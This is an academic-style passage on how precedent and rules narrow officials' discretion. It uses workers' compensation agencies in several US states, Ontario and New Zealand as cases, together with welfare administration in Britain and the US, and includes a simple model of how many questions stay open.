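An official who refuses a payment under a rule can tell the applicant, her own manager and a newspaper that she had no choice. If she relies on her own judgement and it goes wrong, the mistake is hers. So she will often prefer to cite a rule, even one that fits the case badly. *The Dynamics of Formal Organization* (Osadchiy, 2011) argues that people in organizations with many rules tend to assume that the rules cover everything, and feel strong pressure to bring each new case under one of them.

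His example is the treasurer of a university department, who approved research expenses on a form with fixed categories. The university's finance department reviewed her decisions. One category, "conference presentations", covered registration, travel and accommodation. Some conferences also required speakers to join the association that ran them, but the form did not mention membership fees. After some thought and consultation, the treasurer decided that the category covered them. Such requests became more common. Then somebody requested a membership fee unrelated to any conference. This would have been very hard to justify under the form alone, but after the earlier approvals, and under pressure from the department, she approved it.

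The treasurer may not have been trying to avoid blame, but the form would have protected her in the same way. She had a real choice about the first membership fee, and recording it under an existing category made it look routine. That choice then weakened her grounds for refusing the later request. The precedent limited her discretion by making the department more generous, so officials can lose discretion without becoming stricter.

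### Who chooses the test case

The parties also influence which precedents exist. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) contrasts repeat players, who have many similar cases, with "one-shotters", who rarely use the courts, such as people injured in car accidents. A one-shotter mainly wants the money at stake in his own case. A repeat player also wants a favourable rule, and may give up money in one case to get it. Galanter assumes that courts and similar agencies are too busy to decide every case, so most settle. A repeat player can then settle the cases likely to produce an unfavourable rule and fight those likely to produce a favourable one.

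Suppose an accident board pays 20 weeks' wages for a lost ring finger but has not yet decided how to count a stiff one. An insurer expects 100 stiff-finger claims a year, which will cost it 2,000 weeks' wages if the board treats stiffness as a full loss. The first claimant is a sawyer who can no longer hold his tools. The insurer pays him the full 20 weeks' wages to withdraw his claim, so the board makes no ruling. The next claimant is a night watchman whose finger bends almost normally. The insurer offers him nothing, hires a good lawyer and wins a ruling that a stiff finger is not a lost one. The insurer has spent 20 weeks' wages and a lawyer's fee to save up to 2,000 weeks' wages a year.

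The sawyer did well, and the board may have been right about the watchman. Later claimants lose because the board announced its rule in a case that did not resemble theirs. Galanter points out that this tactic doesn't require an official doctrine of precedent. One outcome only has to affect the next in a way the repeat player can predict, as it did in California's agencies before 1997.

His evidence for this step is mixed. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, was selective, approving appeals in only a tenth of the defeats that the government could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. But the government won about 70 per cent of the appeals it brought, not much more than the two-thirds that appellants won in general. Its advantage was greater when the other side appealed, which careful choice of appeals can't explain.

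Galanter himself doubted that rules were the main reason for settling, since only a small fraction of litigation involves a dispute about what the rules are. He also noted that settlements can act as precedents when claimants' lawyers share information about them, as happened with car accidents. A union can go further and reverse the insurer's tactic by finding a sawyer who will refuse the 20 weeks and paying for his case.

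Lempert, in *A Classic at 25*, thought that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important in litigation, a quarter of a century after Galanter wrote about it. Part of the difficulty is that insurers are usually both rich and experienced. *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" and Its Heirs*, by Epp, separates Galanter's prediction that parties with more resources do better from his explanation that they are more likely to be repeat players. An insurer's success fits the prediction without proving the explanation. Galanter did not think experience was enough by itself, since a homeless alcoholic whom the police keep arresting is also a repeat player but gains very little from it.

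Interest groups also choose which agency decisions to challenge in court. Epstein (2023) argues that this limits the issues judges can decide, and that judges' interpretations work much like statutes because later courts follow precedent. These interpretations bind an agency more tightly than its own precedents do, because the agency can't overrule a court.

### How many questions stay open?

New precedents settle questions, and changes in what is regulated, such as a new machine or medical treatment, reopen them. A second illustrative model shows where the two might balance. Let *u* be the share of cases that no precedent settles and *n* the number of decisions a year. Each decision settles a share *p* of the questions still open, and settled questions reopen at a yearly rate *v*.

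Decisions close questions at a rate of *pnu*, and change reopens them at a rate of *v*(1 − *u*), since only a settled question can reopen. The open share therefore changes at the rate

d*u*/d*t* = *v*(1 − *u*) − *pnu*.

In the steady state the two flows are equal:

*v*(1 − *u*) = *pnu*
*v* = *u*(*v* + *pn*)
*u* = *v* / (*v* + *pn*)

With *v* = 0.05 and *pn* = 2, *u* is 0.05 / 2.05, or about 2 per cent.

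*pn* can be as high as 2 because many of an agency's decisions may concern questions it has already settled. Suppose the subject contains 200 questions, each case raises one of them at random, and a decision settles the question it raises. Then *p* is 1/200, and 400 decisions a year give *pn* = 2. At these rates, an open question stays open for half a year on average and a settled one stays settled for twenty years, so each question is open for about half a year in every 20.5.

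If no questions are settled at the start, about 15 per cent are still open after one year and 4 per cent after two. The agency settles about 175 questions in its first year, but only about ten a year in the long run.

| Situation | *v* | *pn* | Share of cases still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.05 | 2 | 2.4% |
| Twice as many decisions | 0.05 | 4 | 1.2% |
| A tenth as many decisions | 0.05 | 0.2 | 20% |
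| Subject changes ten times as fast | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |

A large caseload reduces an agency's discretion as well as its free time. But rapid change in the agency's field could keep a fifth of its questions open even when its caseload is heavy.

The model treats every question as equally common. In practice the common ones come up first, so the share of open cases would fall faster than the share of open questions, and the remaining questions would be unusual ones. The model also leaves out settlements, which keep both hard and easy cases away from the agency, and it treats a bad precedent like a good one. Ellison and Holden's *A Theory of Rule Development* presents a formal model that handles this last point better. In their model, a principal who can't describe the right action for every situation uses past cases as examples to define broader or narrower rules for an agent. The process is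 path-dependent, so the cases that happen to come up early affect how well the rules work later. An agency whose first stiff-finger case involves the watchman could end up with a worse rule than one that hears the sawyer first.

### What researchers have counted

In the model, the agency settles fewer questions each year because fewer remain. Schulz (1998) found a similar pattern in the written rules of a large American research university, which created new rules at a slower rate as the total grew. This counted against the theory that bureaucratic rules lead to more rules. Schulz argues that staff respond automatically to problems that already have a rule, so they have fewer new experiences on which to base further rules.

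Osadchiy describes two ways existing rules can discourage new ones. Rule makers are reluctant to write a second rule for a problem that already has one, because the two might conflict. Staff also stretch the old rule to cover new problems, so they never find out whether an alternative would have worked better. Schulz found that a university created rules faster when it had suspended others, as one would expect if the suspended rules had covered problems that then needed new rules. This evidence is indirect, because Schulz counted rules instead of observing problems.

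A slowdown at a regulatory agency might just be ossification, but that explanation is less likely at a university, which can usually change its own rules without public comment or judicial review.

*The Dynamics of Rules* (March, Schulz and Zhou, 2000) follows Stanford University's written rules from 1891 to 1987. According to Vakkuri's Finnish review of the book, *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen* (2002), Stanford created more rules than it abolished, but the total did not grow exponentially. The university's growth was not directly connected to the number of rules. The age of the "rule regime", the book's term for a period when one approach to rulemaking prevails, mattered more. One regime began in 1961, when Stanford adopted an administrative guide. People thought the rules of their own regime were sensible, so they wrote and revised fewer rules during a regime than when one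 regime replaced another.

Other organizations fit less well. Osadchiy reports that Beck and Kieser found 246 personnel rules at a German bank and 655 changes to them in eighteen years. In *The Complexity of Rule Systems, Experience, and Organizational Learning*, they conclude that experience made the rules more stable, as they had expected. But a larger number of rules did not seem to stop the bank from learning, and longer rules were more likely to change. An organization can't keep its rules down if outside regulators keep adding to them. In *Do rules breed rules?*, Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn studied a heavily regulated Dutch gas transport company and found that the stock of rules had grown substantially at every level, from supranational law to the company itself.

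A body of rules can also shrink. *Weber and legal rule evolution* traces a regional water law over 90 years, during which both the number of sections and the amount of text fell. The law repeatedly expanded gradually and then contracted quickly. Most of the growth came from existing sections getting longer, and its causes included court interpretations, changes of governing party, and shocks such as war. These results fit the idea that courts make rules more detailed, but they also show that a legislature can remove many rules at once.

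None of these studies counted decisions in disputes. When an agency hears claims, nearly every contested case includes a party who would gain from finding a gap in the rules, so settled questions may be reopened more often there than at a university.

### Why a new rule raises new questions

A rule that settles ordinary cases also creates a boundary, and people near it have something new to argue about. Osadchiy takes an example from a history of the port of Rotterdam. An 1883 bye-law reserved permanent berths for liner services, meaning ships that ran to a schedule for many different customers. Most of the liners people had in mind sailed daily or weekly. In 1891 the firm Wm. H. Müller & Co. asked for a berth without naming the ships, and when it later named them, most were bi-weekly services. The bye-law did not define a liner service, so the city council had to decide whether these ships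 qualified, and it granted the berth. The bye-law had made a ship's timetable legally important, and after 1891 the owner of an even less frequent service could cite the Müller decision.

More precise wording would have changed the subject of the argument without ending it. Because California's 1913 compensation formula set an exact boundary, both sides had good reason to fight over whether a young worker's disability rating was 69 or 70. Schulz, Jennings and Patient (2008) similarly treat legal change in general as an interplay between rules and the problems they attract.

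Rules also become connected to each other, according to *The Dynamics of Embedded Rules*, a study of how rule networks affect the use of new knowledge in healthcare. If an accident board's definition of a lost finger also determines who qualifies for retraining, a ruling on whether a stiff finger counts as lost can affect eligibility for retraining, even if nobody mentioned retraining at the hearing.

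The second model can include this effect. If each decision that closes a question also reopens a settled one with probability *k*, the steady-state share of open questions becomes *v* / (*v* + (1 − *k*)*pn*). With *v* = 0.05 and *pn* = 2, a *k* of 0.5 roughly doubles the open share, to just under 5 per cent, and a *k* of 0.9 raises it to 20 per cent. Precedents therefore narrow an agency's choices quickly only if most of them settle more questions than they reopen. The railway rulings that Landis complained about probably had a *k* closer to 0.9.

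### Ways around a precedent

An official can avoid following a precedent by distinguishing it, which means finding a difference that justifies another result. This gives her some freedom in the case at hand, but it usually leaves her colleagues with more detailed law. Suppose an accident board has a precedent that counts a stiff finger as half a loss, worth 10 weeks of compensation, and a hearing officer thinks this is unfair to the worker before her. The earlier worker's finger was stiff at the tip, but this worker's is stiff at the knuckle and gets in the way when he grips a tool, so she awards 15 weeks. The board now has two rules for stiff fingers, and the next insurer will argue about which joint matters.

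The board could instead overrule the precedent and declare that half a loss was wrong. This would restore its discretion in all later cases. But workers who accepted 10 weeks under the old rule will feel cheated, and insurers will complain that they set their premiums by it. The board also has to give a reason for the change that courts will accept. When an agency overrules a precedent, it often loses some of the time that precedents saved, because more parties will think old questions are worth arguing again.

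An agency may also be able to keep a decision from becoming a precedent. California's precedent-decision statute, section 11425.60 of the Government Code, gives many state agencies this power. The legislature passed it in 1995, and it took effect in July 1997. As Jacobs explains, an agency under the statute designates as a precedent any decision, or part of one, that contains a significant legal or policy determination likely to recur. It must list its precedents in a public index and update it at least once a year if there are new ones. Nobody may rely on a decision as precedent unless the agency has designated and indexed it. The agency may also designate decisions from before 1997.

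The statute leaves the choice of precedents almost entirely to the agency. Courts can't review a designation or a failure to designate, and designation doesn't count as rulemaking, so the agency doesn't have to follow the procedure for a new regulation. Jacobs argues that a general standard in a designated decision still has the same force as a regulation. In his view, it controls later cases on the same issue and limits the agency's discretion in enforcement until the agency expressly reverses or modifies it. This shifts some discretion from hearing officers to the people who choose the precedents.

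This gives an agency a partial defence against the insurer's tactics. If the night watchman's claim is a poor basis for a general rule, the board can decide it and leave it off the index. But the board has no decision to designate in the sawyer's case, because the insurer paid him to withdraw.

The statute is less effective against the habit that Jacobs found in the older agencies. A hearing officer who has decided a dozen stiff-finger claims will remember what she awarded, whether or not the agency has indexed any of them. Jacobs expected most private parties would not subscribe to the indexes or know about the official register that advertised them, and he wanted the legislature to make agencies publish their precedents online. That would help a claimant find the designated decisions, but the insurer that took part in all twelve cases would still have its own file on the decisions that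 were not designated.

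## Did other workers' compensation agencies change in the same way?

About a dozen American states left workers' compensation to their ordinary courts when they first adopted it, so they had no agency that could turn into a court. The National Commission on State Workmen's Compensation Laws, a federal body that reviewed the state systems, counted 12 in its *Compendium on Workmen's Compensation* (1973). *Processing Workers' Compensation Claims in Illinois* (1982) counts 14, including every state that tried courts before 1920. By 1972 only Alabama, Louisiana, New Mexico, Tennessee and Wyoming still used courts.

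These states moved in the opposite direction from California. A judge hears the claims that people file, but a compensation scheme also needs someone to collect accident reports, check payments and notice when they stop. Four of the five remaining court states had set up small offices for some of this work. The offices in Alabama and Tennessee compiled accident statistics and reviewed uncontested claims, and Wyoming's ran the state insurance fund. Louisiana had no agency and did not require employers to report injuries.

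Some agencies still held court-like hearings after taking over claims from the courts. New Jersey had moved its claims from judges to a labour department, and by 1972 the department employed 12 referees and 34 "judges of compensation". A referee could usually see a worker within two to four weeks and recommend a payment after a state doctor had examined the injury. Either side could reject the recommendation and ask for a formal hearing. Monroe Berkowitz, an economist who studied the state agencies, found that a few New Jersey physicians regularly testified for workers.

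### Agencies that started out passive

The National Commission's history of compensation agencies nearly reverses Nonet's. In this account, early commissions saw judging contested claims as their main task, and many later began to advise workers, promote safety and supervise medical care. That account is too simple, since California's 1913 commission began with safety orders and an insurance fund, and Washington's commissioners wrote in 1912 that their law should replace the concealment of fault with "a spirit of frank study of causes".

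But the history fits the many states whose reformers had expected a no-fault scheme to run itself. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Workmen's Compensation in the United States* (1954), Max Kossoris complained that too many administrators "continue to serve only as adjudicators of contested claims". He added that the statutes often left administrators little choice, because they were based on the assumption that each injured worker would look after his own rights. Agencies that were passive for this reason had been passive from the start.

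It is harder to establish how agencies divided their staff between disputes and supervision. The National Commission reported that contested claims were a fairly small share of the total but took up much of employees' time. Few agencies had medical staff, and eighteen states relied on a labour department's safety division. In 1972, only 62 of the New York board's 1,505 employees, or 4 per cent, were referees. That figure understates the work on disputes, because clerks and doctors also supported the hearings.

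New York's agency adopted court-like hearings so that it could supervise insurers more actively. Workers and insurers there used to agree on payments between themselves, until an inquiry in 1919 sampled these agreements and found striking underpayments. The state then began giving both sides notice and a chance to be heard before closing any claim. Referees questioned witnesses themselves and often ordered examinations by the board's own doctors.

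### Wisconsin and Illinois

Wisconsin's agency supervised claims without holding as many hearings. An insurer had to start paying as soon as it knew the facts, unless it told the agency it was contesting the claim. The agency wrote to injured workers about their rights and checked the insurers' reports. It also published tables that named insurers and ranked them by how promptly they paid. Its administrators thought these tables were very effective. The lawyers who heard disputes also answered letters about other claims.

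In 1970 the Wisconsin agency closed 39,088 claims without a hearing or conference, and another 719 after an informal hearing or pretrial conference. Only 157 cases reached the full commission on appeal. Running the agency cost 1.7 per cent of what the scheme paid out.

In Illinois the worker and the insurer had to agree on terms, and the commission concentrated on cases where they couldn't. The parties contested more than half of the cases, including those that ended in a compromise. The National Commission said that Illinois had traditionally neglected uncontested claims. Yet two decades earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported that underpaid workers were gaining many thousands of dollars a year through the state's routine checks.

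Illinois may have let those checks lapse. By the early 1980s, nobody had ever enforced the penalty for failing to report an injury, and the commission had neglected its injury statistics. Officials blamed a lack of money and problems with computer programs. If Illinois did lose initiative this way, precedent seems to have had little to do with it.

The contrast with Wisconsin suggests that supervision prevents disputes, since a worker whose cheque arrives on time has less need for a lawyer. But disputes could also reduce supervision, because an agency with thousands of them has fewer staff for supervision. The two states also differed in their industries, benefits and lawyers. New Hampshire would be a better test because it had recently switched to Wisconsin's payment system, so one could compare its disputes before and after the switch.

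### What happened to 6,652 claims

By 1978 critics were describing a litigation explosion in Illinois. One of them, Douglas Stevenson, blamed workers' lawyers, whose fees were a share of the award, and pointed to the growth in disputed claims since 1950. *Processing Workers' Compensation Claims in Illinois* tested the charge by following every claim filed in 1978 whose docket number ended in zero, 6,652 of roughly 66,300. Most of these claims were disputed, because undisputed injuries seldom led to a filing.

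By September 1981, 234 of the claims from 1978, or about one in 280, had reached the state courts. A few slower cases may have followed. Many more claims involved lawyers. In its 1979 handbook, the commission told injured workers that the employer "is always represented by an attorney", but it toned this down after employers' lawyers objected. According to the people she interviewed, most of the contested cases with lawyers concerned permanent partial disability, which also caused much of the argument in California.

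She concluded that litigation might not be as excessive as the critics claimed, whether measured by lawyers or by lawsuits. Part of the disagreement was over definitions, since Stevenson called any contested claim "litigation" while she preferred to keep the term for action in court. She also thought nobody had a precise enough standard for how much controversy was too much.

The court figures are good evidence that few Illinois claims reached a judge, but weaker evidence of how much law influenced the rest. The National Commission noted that the few compensation cases courts decided settled many critical points of law. Illinois lawyers and arbitrators also shared an unwritten sense of what each injury was worth. A lawyer new to the commission would have had little chance of winning anything, because he wouldn't have known the informal rules.

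The commission used a court's procedure but left most decisions to the parties. It did not supervise settlements closely either. An arbitrator could refuse one if, for example, the worker was still under medical care, but in the sample of 6,652 claims, arbitrators had withheld approval of only one settlement. Groups of lawyers routinely lined up to ask for three-month postponements, hoping to settle before the next date.

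### The selection problem

An agency can look like a court simply because undisputed claims never reach it. Two states might each have 10,000 injuries and 500 disputes a year. In one, employers report every injury to the agency, so disputes make up 5 per cent of its files. In the other, only disputes reach the agency, so they make up all of its files. Workers and insurers behave the same way in both states, but someone reading the second agency's files would think that every claim is disputed.

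States differed in which injuries employers had to report. In 1972 Massachusetts employers had to report all injuries, while Michigan employers generally had to report only deaths, specific losses such as that of a hand, and disabilities of seven days or more. The same number of disputes would therefore be a larger share of reported injuries in Michigan. In 1971 half the states could not estimate what share of reported injuries was disputed. The share was below 5 per cent in eleven of the others and ranged from 5 to more than 50 per cent in the remaining fourteen. A later federal study put the uncontested share of claims at only 40.4 per cent.

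Illinois shows how much the answer depends on the number of injuries one assumes. Dividing the 66,300 claims filed in 1978 by three available figures gives three very different rates:

| Source of the injury figure | Injuries a year | Claims filed as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate that probably came from the national injury rate | 400,000 | 17% |
| Reports reaching the commission, at 7,000 a fortnight | 182,000 | 36% |
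| Insurers' reports for 1972–75, yearly average | 52,500 | 126% |

None of these is a true rate of dispute. The fortnightly reports included duplicates and injuries that needed only first aid. The insurers' figures left out self-insured employers and came from earlier years, which helps explain how claims could outnumber injuries. Still, the first two figures suggest a much lower rate of dispute in Illinois than its commission's docket did.

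The same problem affects Nonet's case. After 1945 another California agency compiled the accident statistics, so the commission's files would tend to make it look like a court even if most injured workers were receiving their money without trouble. But a worker who didn't dispute a payment hadn't necessarily received the right amount. The underpaid New Yorkers of 1919 had signed agreements, so their claims would have counted as uncontested.

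### When the insurer is also the judge

From 1925 Arizona's Industrial Commission ran the state's compensation fund, decided what injured workers should receive from it, and heard their objections to those decisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explained that people distrusted this arrangement because such a board was in much the same position as a private insurance company, and its first interest was supposedly to protect the fund. Ohio had responded by letting workers retry denied claims before a jury. Warren Pillsbury, a federal compensation official, thought juries were a poor remedy because they were slow and expensive and gave policy decisions to people with no experience of the field.

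Arizona instead separated the jobs of insurer and judge. In 1968 the legislature passed a reorganization, effective in 1969, that made the State Compensation Fund a separate body and let private insurers compete with it. The insurer now made the first decision on a claim, and a worker who disagreed could ask the commission for a hearing. This removed the commission's financial interest in the result, but it also left the commission judging mainly disputed claims.

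Arizona's commission kept its safety work, which California's had lost along with its insurance fund. In 1972 the Arizona commission had five part-time commissioners paid $50 a day, 12 hearing officers and a senior hearing officer, and it still had a safety director and safety staff. A legislature could therefore separate the insurance fund from the commission that judged claims without also taking away the commission's inspectors.

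Oregon's commission also ran the insurance fund, and it tried to keep its hearings from becoming trials. Its chairman, Paul Gurske, described them in the 1954 bulletin as "administrative investigations". The commission did not apply strict rules of evidence or file a written answer to the worker's petition. After every fatal accident, it held a separate hearing, mainly to preserve the facts and learn how to prevent another accident.

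Lawyers still prepared nearly all petitions, even though the state's supreme court had held that petitions need not use formal legal language. One likely reason is that a worker who left an objection out of the petition could not raise it later, even before a jury on appeal. Gurske thought hearings went faster when the hearing officer questioned witnesses first, but Oregon seldom used this method because lawyers generally disliked it.

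### Ontario and New Zealand

Ontario's scheme, which took effect in 1915, went further than Oregon's in keeping out courts and lawyers. William Meredith, the province's chief justice, had recommended a board that would collect contributions from employers, investigate injuries and pay workers from a common fund. Most employers paid contributions based largely on their industry, so they had little to gain by fighting one worker's claim. The board's decisions were final, and the law did not require it to follow legal precedent strictly.

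By 1954, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, two recent Canadian court decisions had found a limited right to review boards that were supposed to be exempt from review. One of them concerned Manitoba's compensation board. Courts could apparently review most questions of law but not reweigh the evidence.

For decades, Ontario workers who disagreed with the workers' compensation board appealed mainly to other officials inside it. In 1985 the province opened an independent appeals tribunal, which heard representatives of both sides and published written reasons. The province also set up public offices to advise workers and employers. During the same decade the board began charging many employers more directly for their own workers' injuries, which gave them a new reason to dispute claims. A statute that took effect in 1998 set time limits for appeals and required the tribunal to apply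 the board's written policies.

Appeals, paid representatives and detailed rules therefore grew in Ontario about seventy years after the scheme began. Ontario added a court-like body to its compensation system, but the board itself did not become one. It went on collecting contributions, investigating injuries and paying undisputed claims.

New Zealand removed the private opponent from injury claims. Its Accident Compensation Act of 1972, which took effect in 1974, created a public commission to pay for accidental injuries at work and elsewhere. In return, injured people lost the right to sue for ordinary damages. The commission also had to promote safety and rehabilitation. Claimants who disagreed with its decisions could ask for a review, then appeal to a separate authority, and in some cases to the courts.

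Even without an opposing insurer or employer, claimants had many grounds for dispute. The scheme covered injuries from accidents but not most illnesses, so someone disabled by a stroke could receive far less than someone disabled by a fall. It was especially hard to decide which injuries from medical treatment to cover. In 1992 Parliament defined a "medical mishap" as a severe result of proper treatment that would occur in no more than 1 per cent of cases, which gave patients good reason to dispute whether the probability of a complication was 0.9 or 1.1 per cent. Parliament replaced this test in 2005 with a broader category of treatment injury.

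### Starting design and outcome

| Place | Earlier design | Main parties to disputes | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Ordinary courts | Workers and employers or insurers | Courts still decided disputes in 1972, and a small office reviewed other claims |
| New Jersey | Ordinary courts | Workers and employers or insurers | Agency with informal referees and its own judges |
| New York | Agency that relied on private agreements | Workers and insurers | Hearings for supervision as well as disputes |
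| Wisconsin | Agency that supervised insurers' payments | Workers and insurers | Still active in 1970 |
| Illinois | Agency that relied on private agreements | Workers and employers or insurers, usually through lawyers | Mostly passive by 1978 |
| Arizona | Commission that was also the insurer | Workers and the commission's own fund | Separate insurers, with hearings and safety work still at the commission |
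| Ontario | Board that investigated and paid claims | Workers and the board, with employers more involved from the 1980s | Board still paid claims, and an independent tribunal heard appeals |
| New Zealand | Public accident commission | Claimants and the commission | Public body still paid claims, with reviews, appeals and detailed definitions |

Legal disputes of some form developed under every design, even where the founders had tried to prevent them. The agencies differed much more in how they treated undisputed claims. Wisconsin's hearing officers judged contested cases and also helped supervise uncontested ones, so an agency could do legal work and still act on its own initiative. Illinois had a similar mix of private insurers and disputed injuries, but its commission did much less unless somebody filed a claim.

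## What happened to discretion in welfare and disability benefits?

Between the 1930s and the 1980s, detailed rules replaced much of welfare officials' discretion in Britain and the United States, and some of the strongest pressure for rules came from claimants' own advocates. This happened even though welfare claims usually have no opposing party, whereas in most workers' compensation hearings an insurer or employer with money at stake argued against paying. The official who decides a welfare claim works for the government that pays it, and few claimants can afford a lawyer.

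### Britain's scale and its exceptions

Parliament created the Unemployment Assistance Board in 1934 to support unemployed people who had no insurance benefit. The Board tested their means and paid them on one national scale, which replaced the separate scales set by local committees. Its first scale cut many people's payments in 1935, and after protests the government suspended the cuts within weeks. Claimants could appeal to local tribunals, but Bradley (1985), in *Recent Reform of Social Security Adjudication in Great Britain*, writes that the tribunals were meant more to shield the system from political attack than to protect individual rights. According to Bradshaw (1979), in *Legalism and discretion*, it would not have occurred to the Board's officials that claimants should have rights.

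In 1948 the National Assistance Board took over means-tested payments for nearly everyone outside full-time work. William Beveridge, whose 1942 report was the basis of the post-war welfare system, had expected social insurance to leave this programme with so few claimants that officials could consider each one's circumstances. Instead it had about two million, so the Board relied on its standard scale of payments and discouraged officers from using their power to add money in exceptional circumstances. Even so, *"Proportional" vs. "Creative" Justice* (Handler, 1980) reports that more than a quarter of claimants had a weekly addition as early as 1948, mostly for laundry, domestic help or special diets.

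Parliament tried to reverse this in 1966. It replaced the Board with a Supplementary Benefits Commission, gave claimants a legal entitlement to the basic benefit, and raised the rate for pensioners and other long-term claimants by roughly the average addition. The number of people with weekly additions fell from 1,157,000 in 1965 to 594,000 in 1967, but by 1976 it had climbed to 1,431,000, or 49 per cent of all claimants. The Commission could also make single payments for exceptional needs such as bedding or a removal van, and these payments grew too.

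| | 1968 | 1973 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly additions for heating | 143,000 | 503,000 | 1,546,000 |
| All weekly additions | 540,000 | 1,088,000 | 2,165,000 |
| Single payments during the year | 470,000 | 808,000 | 1,199,000 |
| Average single payment | £5.80 | £11.51 | £30.01 |

The number of claimants rose by 11 per cent between 1968 and 1976, while single payments rose by 137 per cent, so the increase in claimants explains little of this growth. Most claimants received no single payment in a given year. Figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1980) show that 516,000 of the 2,932,000 people claiming in November 1978, or about 18 per cent, had received one in the previous twelve months.

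The weekly additions had become fairly routine, although the table seems to show officials using more and more discretion. Claimants whose frailty restricted their movement got 70p a week for extra heating, and housebound claimants got £1.40. Officers rarely paid more than the set amounts. Heating accounted for 71 per cent of weekly additions in 1978, so most of these nominally discretionary payments followed a tariff.

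Single payments still depended on the officer. The Commission's inspectors studied 24 local offices and found that staff seldom opened the guidelines on single payments except for something unusual, such as a funeral. Staff relied on experience and on colleagues, and nobody supervised these decisions systematically. Many officers also had strong feelings about claimants, and sympathized more with the elderly and parents of young children than with the unemployed. The inspectors disagreed with very few of the individual decisions they checked, but they doubted that staff applied common standards even within one office.

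The Commission had tried to produce common standards by writing instructions, which by the 1970s filled volumes and were frequently amended. Handler describes this as a shift from "officer discretion" to "Commission discretion", because the choice moved from the person at the counter to the people who wrote the instructions. Claimants could not read the main set, the A code, because the Official Secrets Act covered it, and the Commission's own officers often didn't consult the instructions.

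### Who wanted the British regulations?

The Commission was among the first to ask for change. Its chairman, David Donnison, contrasted "creative justice", which fits a payment to one person's needs, with "proportional justice", which treats people in similar positions alike. He thought a programme with millions of claimants had to choose proportional justice. In its 1975 report, the Commission complained that extra payments required officials to make too many moral judgements, left claimants unsure of their rights and took up staff time. Many local officers agreed, and told the inspectors that the system rewarded people who "shouted the loudest".

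The complaint about staff time holds for single payments but not for weekly additions. Together, they took up about 6 per cent of staff (1,800 of 31,500) and about 6 per cent of net benefit spending. But single payments needed around 1,200 staff to pay out £34 million, while weekly additions needed 600 to pay out £60 million. Each pound of single payments took about three and a half times as much staff time, because it is harder to decide whether a family needs a new bed than to pay £1.40 a week to someone who can't leave the house.

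The Child Poverty Action Group, the best-known organization arguing for poor claimants, also wanted published rights, but it rejected Donnison's choice between two kinds of justice because it thought claimants needed both. It argued that officers made so many extra payments because the basic rates were too low. It had good evidence for this, since at least half of single payments went on clothing and footwear, which the basic rates should already have covered. David Bull, an academic critic of the Commission, expected discretion to return after any reform that left the rates low.

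Judges had less influence, although one test case affected many payments. In the *Simper* case of 1973, which the Child Poverty Action Group supported, the High Court held that the Commission had misused its discretion over heating allowances. Bradshaw writes that thousands of new claimants then received extra money for heating. The number of heating additions more than doubled between 1972 and 1973, though rising need and the Commission's efforts to find eligible pensioners may also have contributed over the decade. The government later changed the legislation under which the claimants had won.

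A government review team that reported in 1978 ruled out major new spending, so it could not recommend raising the rates enough to make most extra payments unnecessary. Appeal tribunals could decide a case afresh and did not have to follow the Commission's policies, and the team feared that their decisions would build up into precedents and take policymaking away from the Commission. The team recommended putting the detailed rules into regulations that would bind officers and tribunals alike, or into a code that tribunals would have to consult.

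Parliament adopted the regulations in 1980. Lynda Chalker, a junior minister, described a shift "from discretion to entitlement" in a written answer in Hansard (1980), and explained that benefit officers would decide claims in place of the Commission. The new scheme began that November, and an advisory committee replaced the Commission. Previously, a claimant who wanted money for a cooker had to persuade an officer that a payment was "reasonable in all the circumstances". Under the new scheme, the claimant had to meet published conditions. These weren't simple, as the *Supplementary Benefit (Single Payments) Regulations 1980* rely on two other sets of regulations and a separate Act to define their terms.

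The new rules did not always change the result. In *CSB 0546 1981*, a claimant's savings were treated as producing income, and the question was whether to deduct mortgage repayments from that income. Before 24 November 1980, a tribunal could choose whether to allow the deduction, and it had refused. From that date, detailed regulations also ruled the deduction out. The claimant could now find out the answer in advance, but could no longer persuade a tribunal to be generous.

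Much of the Commission's discretion went to the minister, who wrote the regulations. Bradley points out that more detailed regulation gave the government greater control over how officials carried out its social policy, but did not guarantee quicker decisions or better treatment of claimants.

British appeals became more like court cases in the same years. In the early 1970s, lawyers took little part in supplementary benefit appeals, nobody could appeal a local tribunal's decision, and precedent had almost no role. From 1980 claimants could appeal on points of law to the Social Security Commissioners, a body of senior lawyers who published selected decisions. From 1984 a lawyer had to chair every local tribunal. But few claims reached a tribunal. In 1983 officials received more than 6 million claims for supplementary benefit, of which about 1.7 million failed or were withdrawn, and tribunals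 decided some 56,000 appeals. That is about one appeal for every 30 unsuccessful claims, and some appeals were about the amount of a benefit rather than its refusal.

The 1980 regulations lasted only until 1988, when the government replaced single payments with a Social Fund. The fund gave officers discretion again but made them work within fixed local budgets. Much of the help now came as loans, and a refused applicant could ask for a review but not appeal to a tribunal. In Britain, therefore, discretion grew again between reforms, and the government also restored it deliberately to control spending.

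### From casework to paperwork in America

American welfare workers once had more discretion than their British counterparts, and they lost more of it. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) began in 1935 and became the country's largest cash programme for the poor, with 11.1 million recipients in 1980. States ran it with federal money. *Legality, Bureaucracy, and Class in the Welfare System* (Simon 1983) describes how the work changed, drawing partly on Simon's experience as a lawyer for welfare recipients in Boston between 1979 and 1981.

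Until the early 1960s, regulations were short, and workers were supposed to act as social workers. A worker visited the family, judged whether the mother was telling the truth and discussed the case with a supervisor. She could add money for a diabetic's diet, for laundry if the family had no washing machine, or for a new baby's crib. She could also decide that the home was not "suitable" and refuse to pay. Some workers forced their way into homes at night to look for evidence that a man lived there. Simon admires the ideals of this period but acknowledges that supervisors were more authoritarian than the theory allowed and that workers often didn't believe claimants.

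Lawyers began to challenge these practices in the 1960s. In 1968 the Supreme Court rejected an Alabama rule that stopped a family's aid if the mother was living with a man. Two years later, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it held that New York could not cut off a family's welfare payments without first offering a hearing. The family could appear in person, bring a lawyer and question the witnesses against it. An official who had not taken part in the original decision had to decide the case on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons. Simon writes in *The Rule of Law and the Two Realms of Welfare Administration* that *Goldberg* is often thought of as the case that extended the rule of law to welfare.

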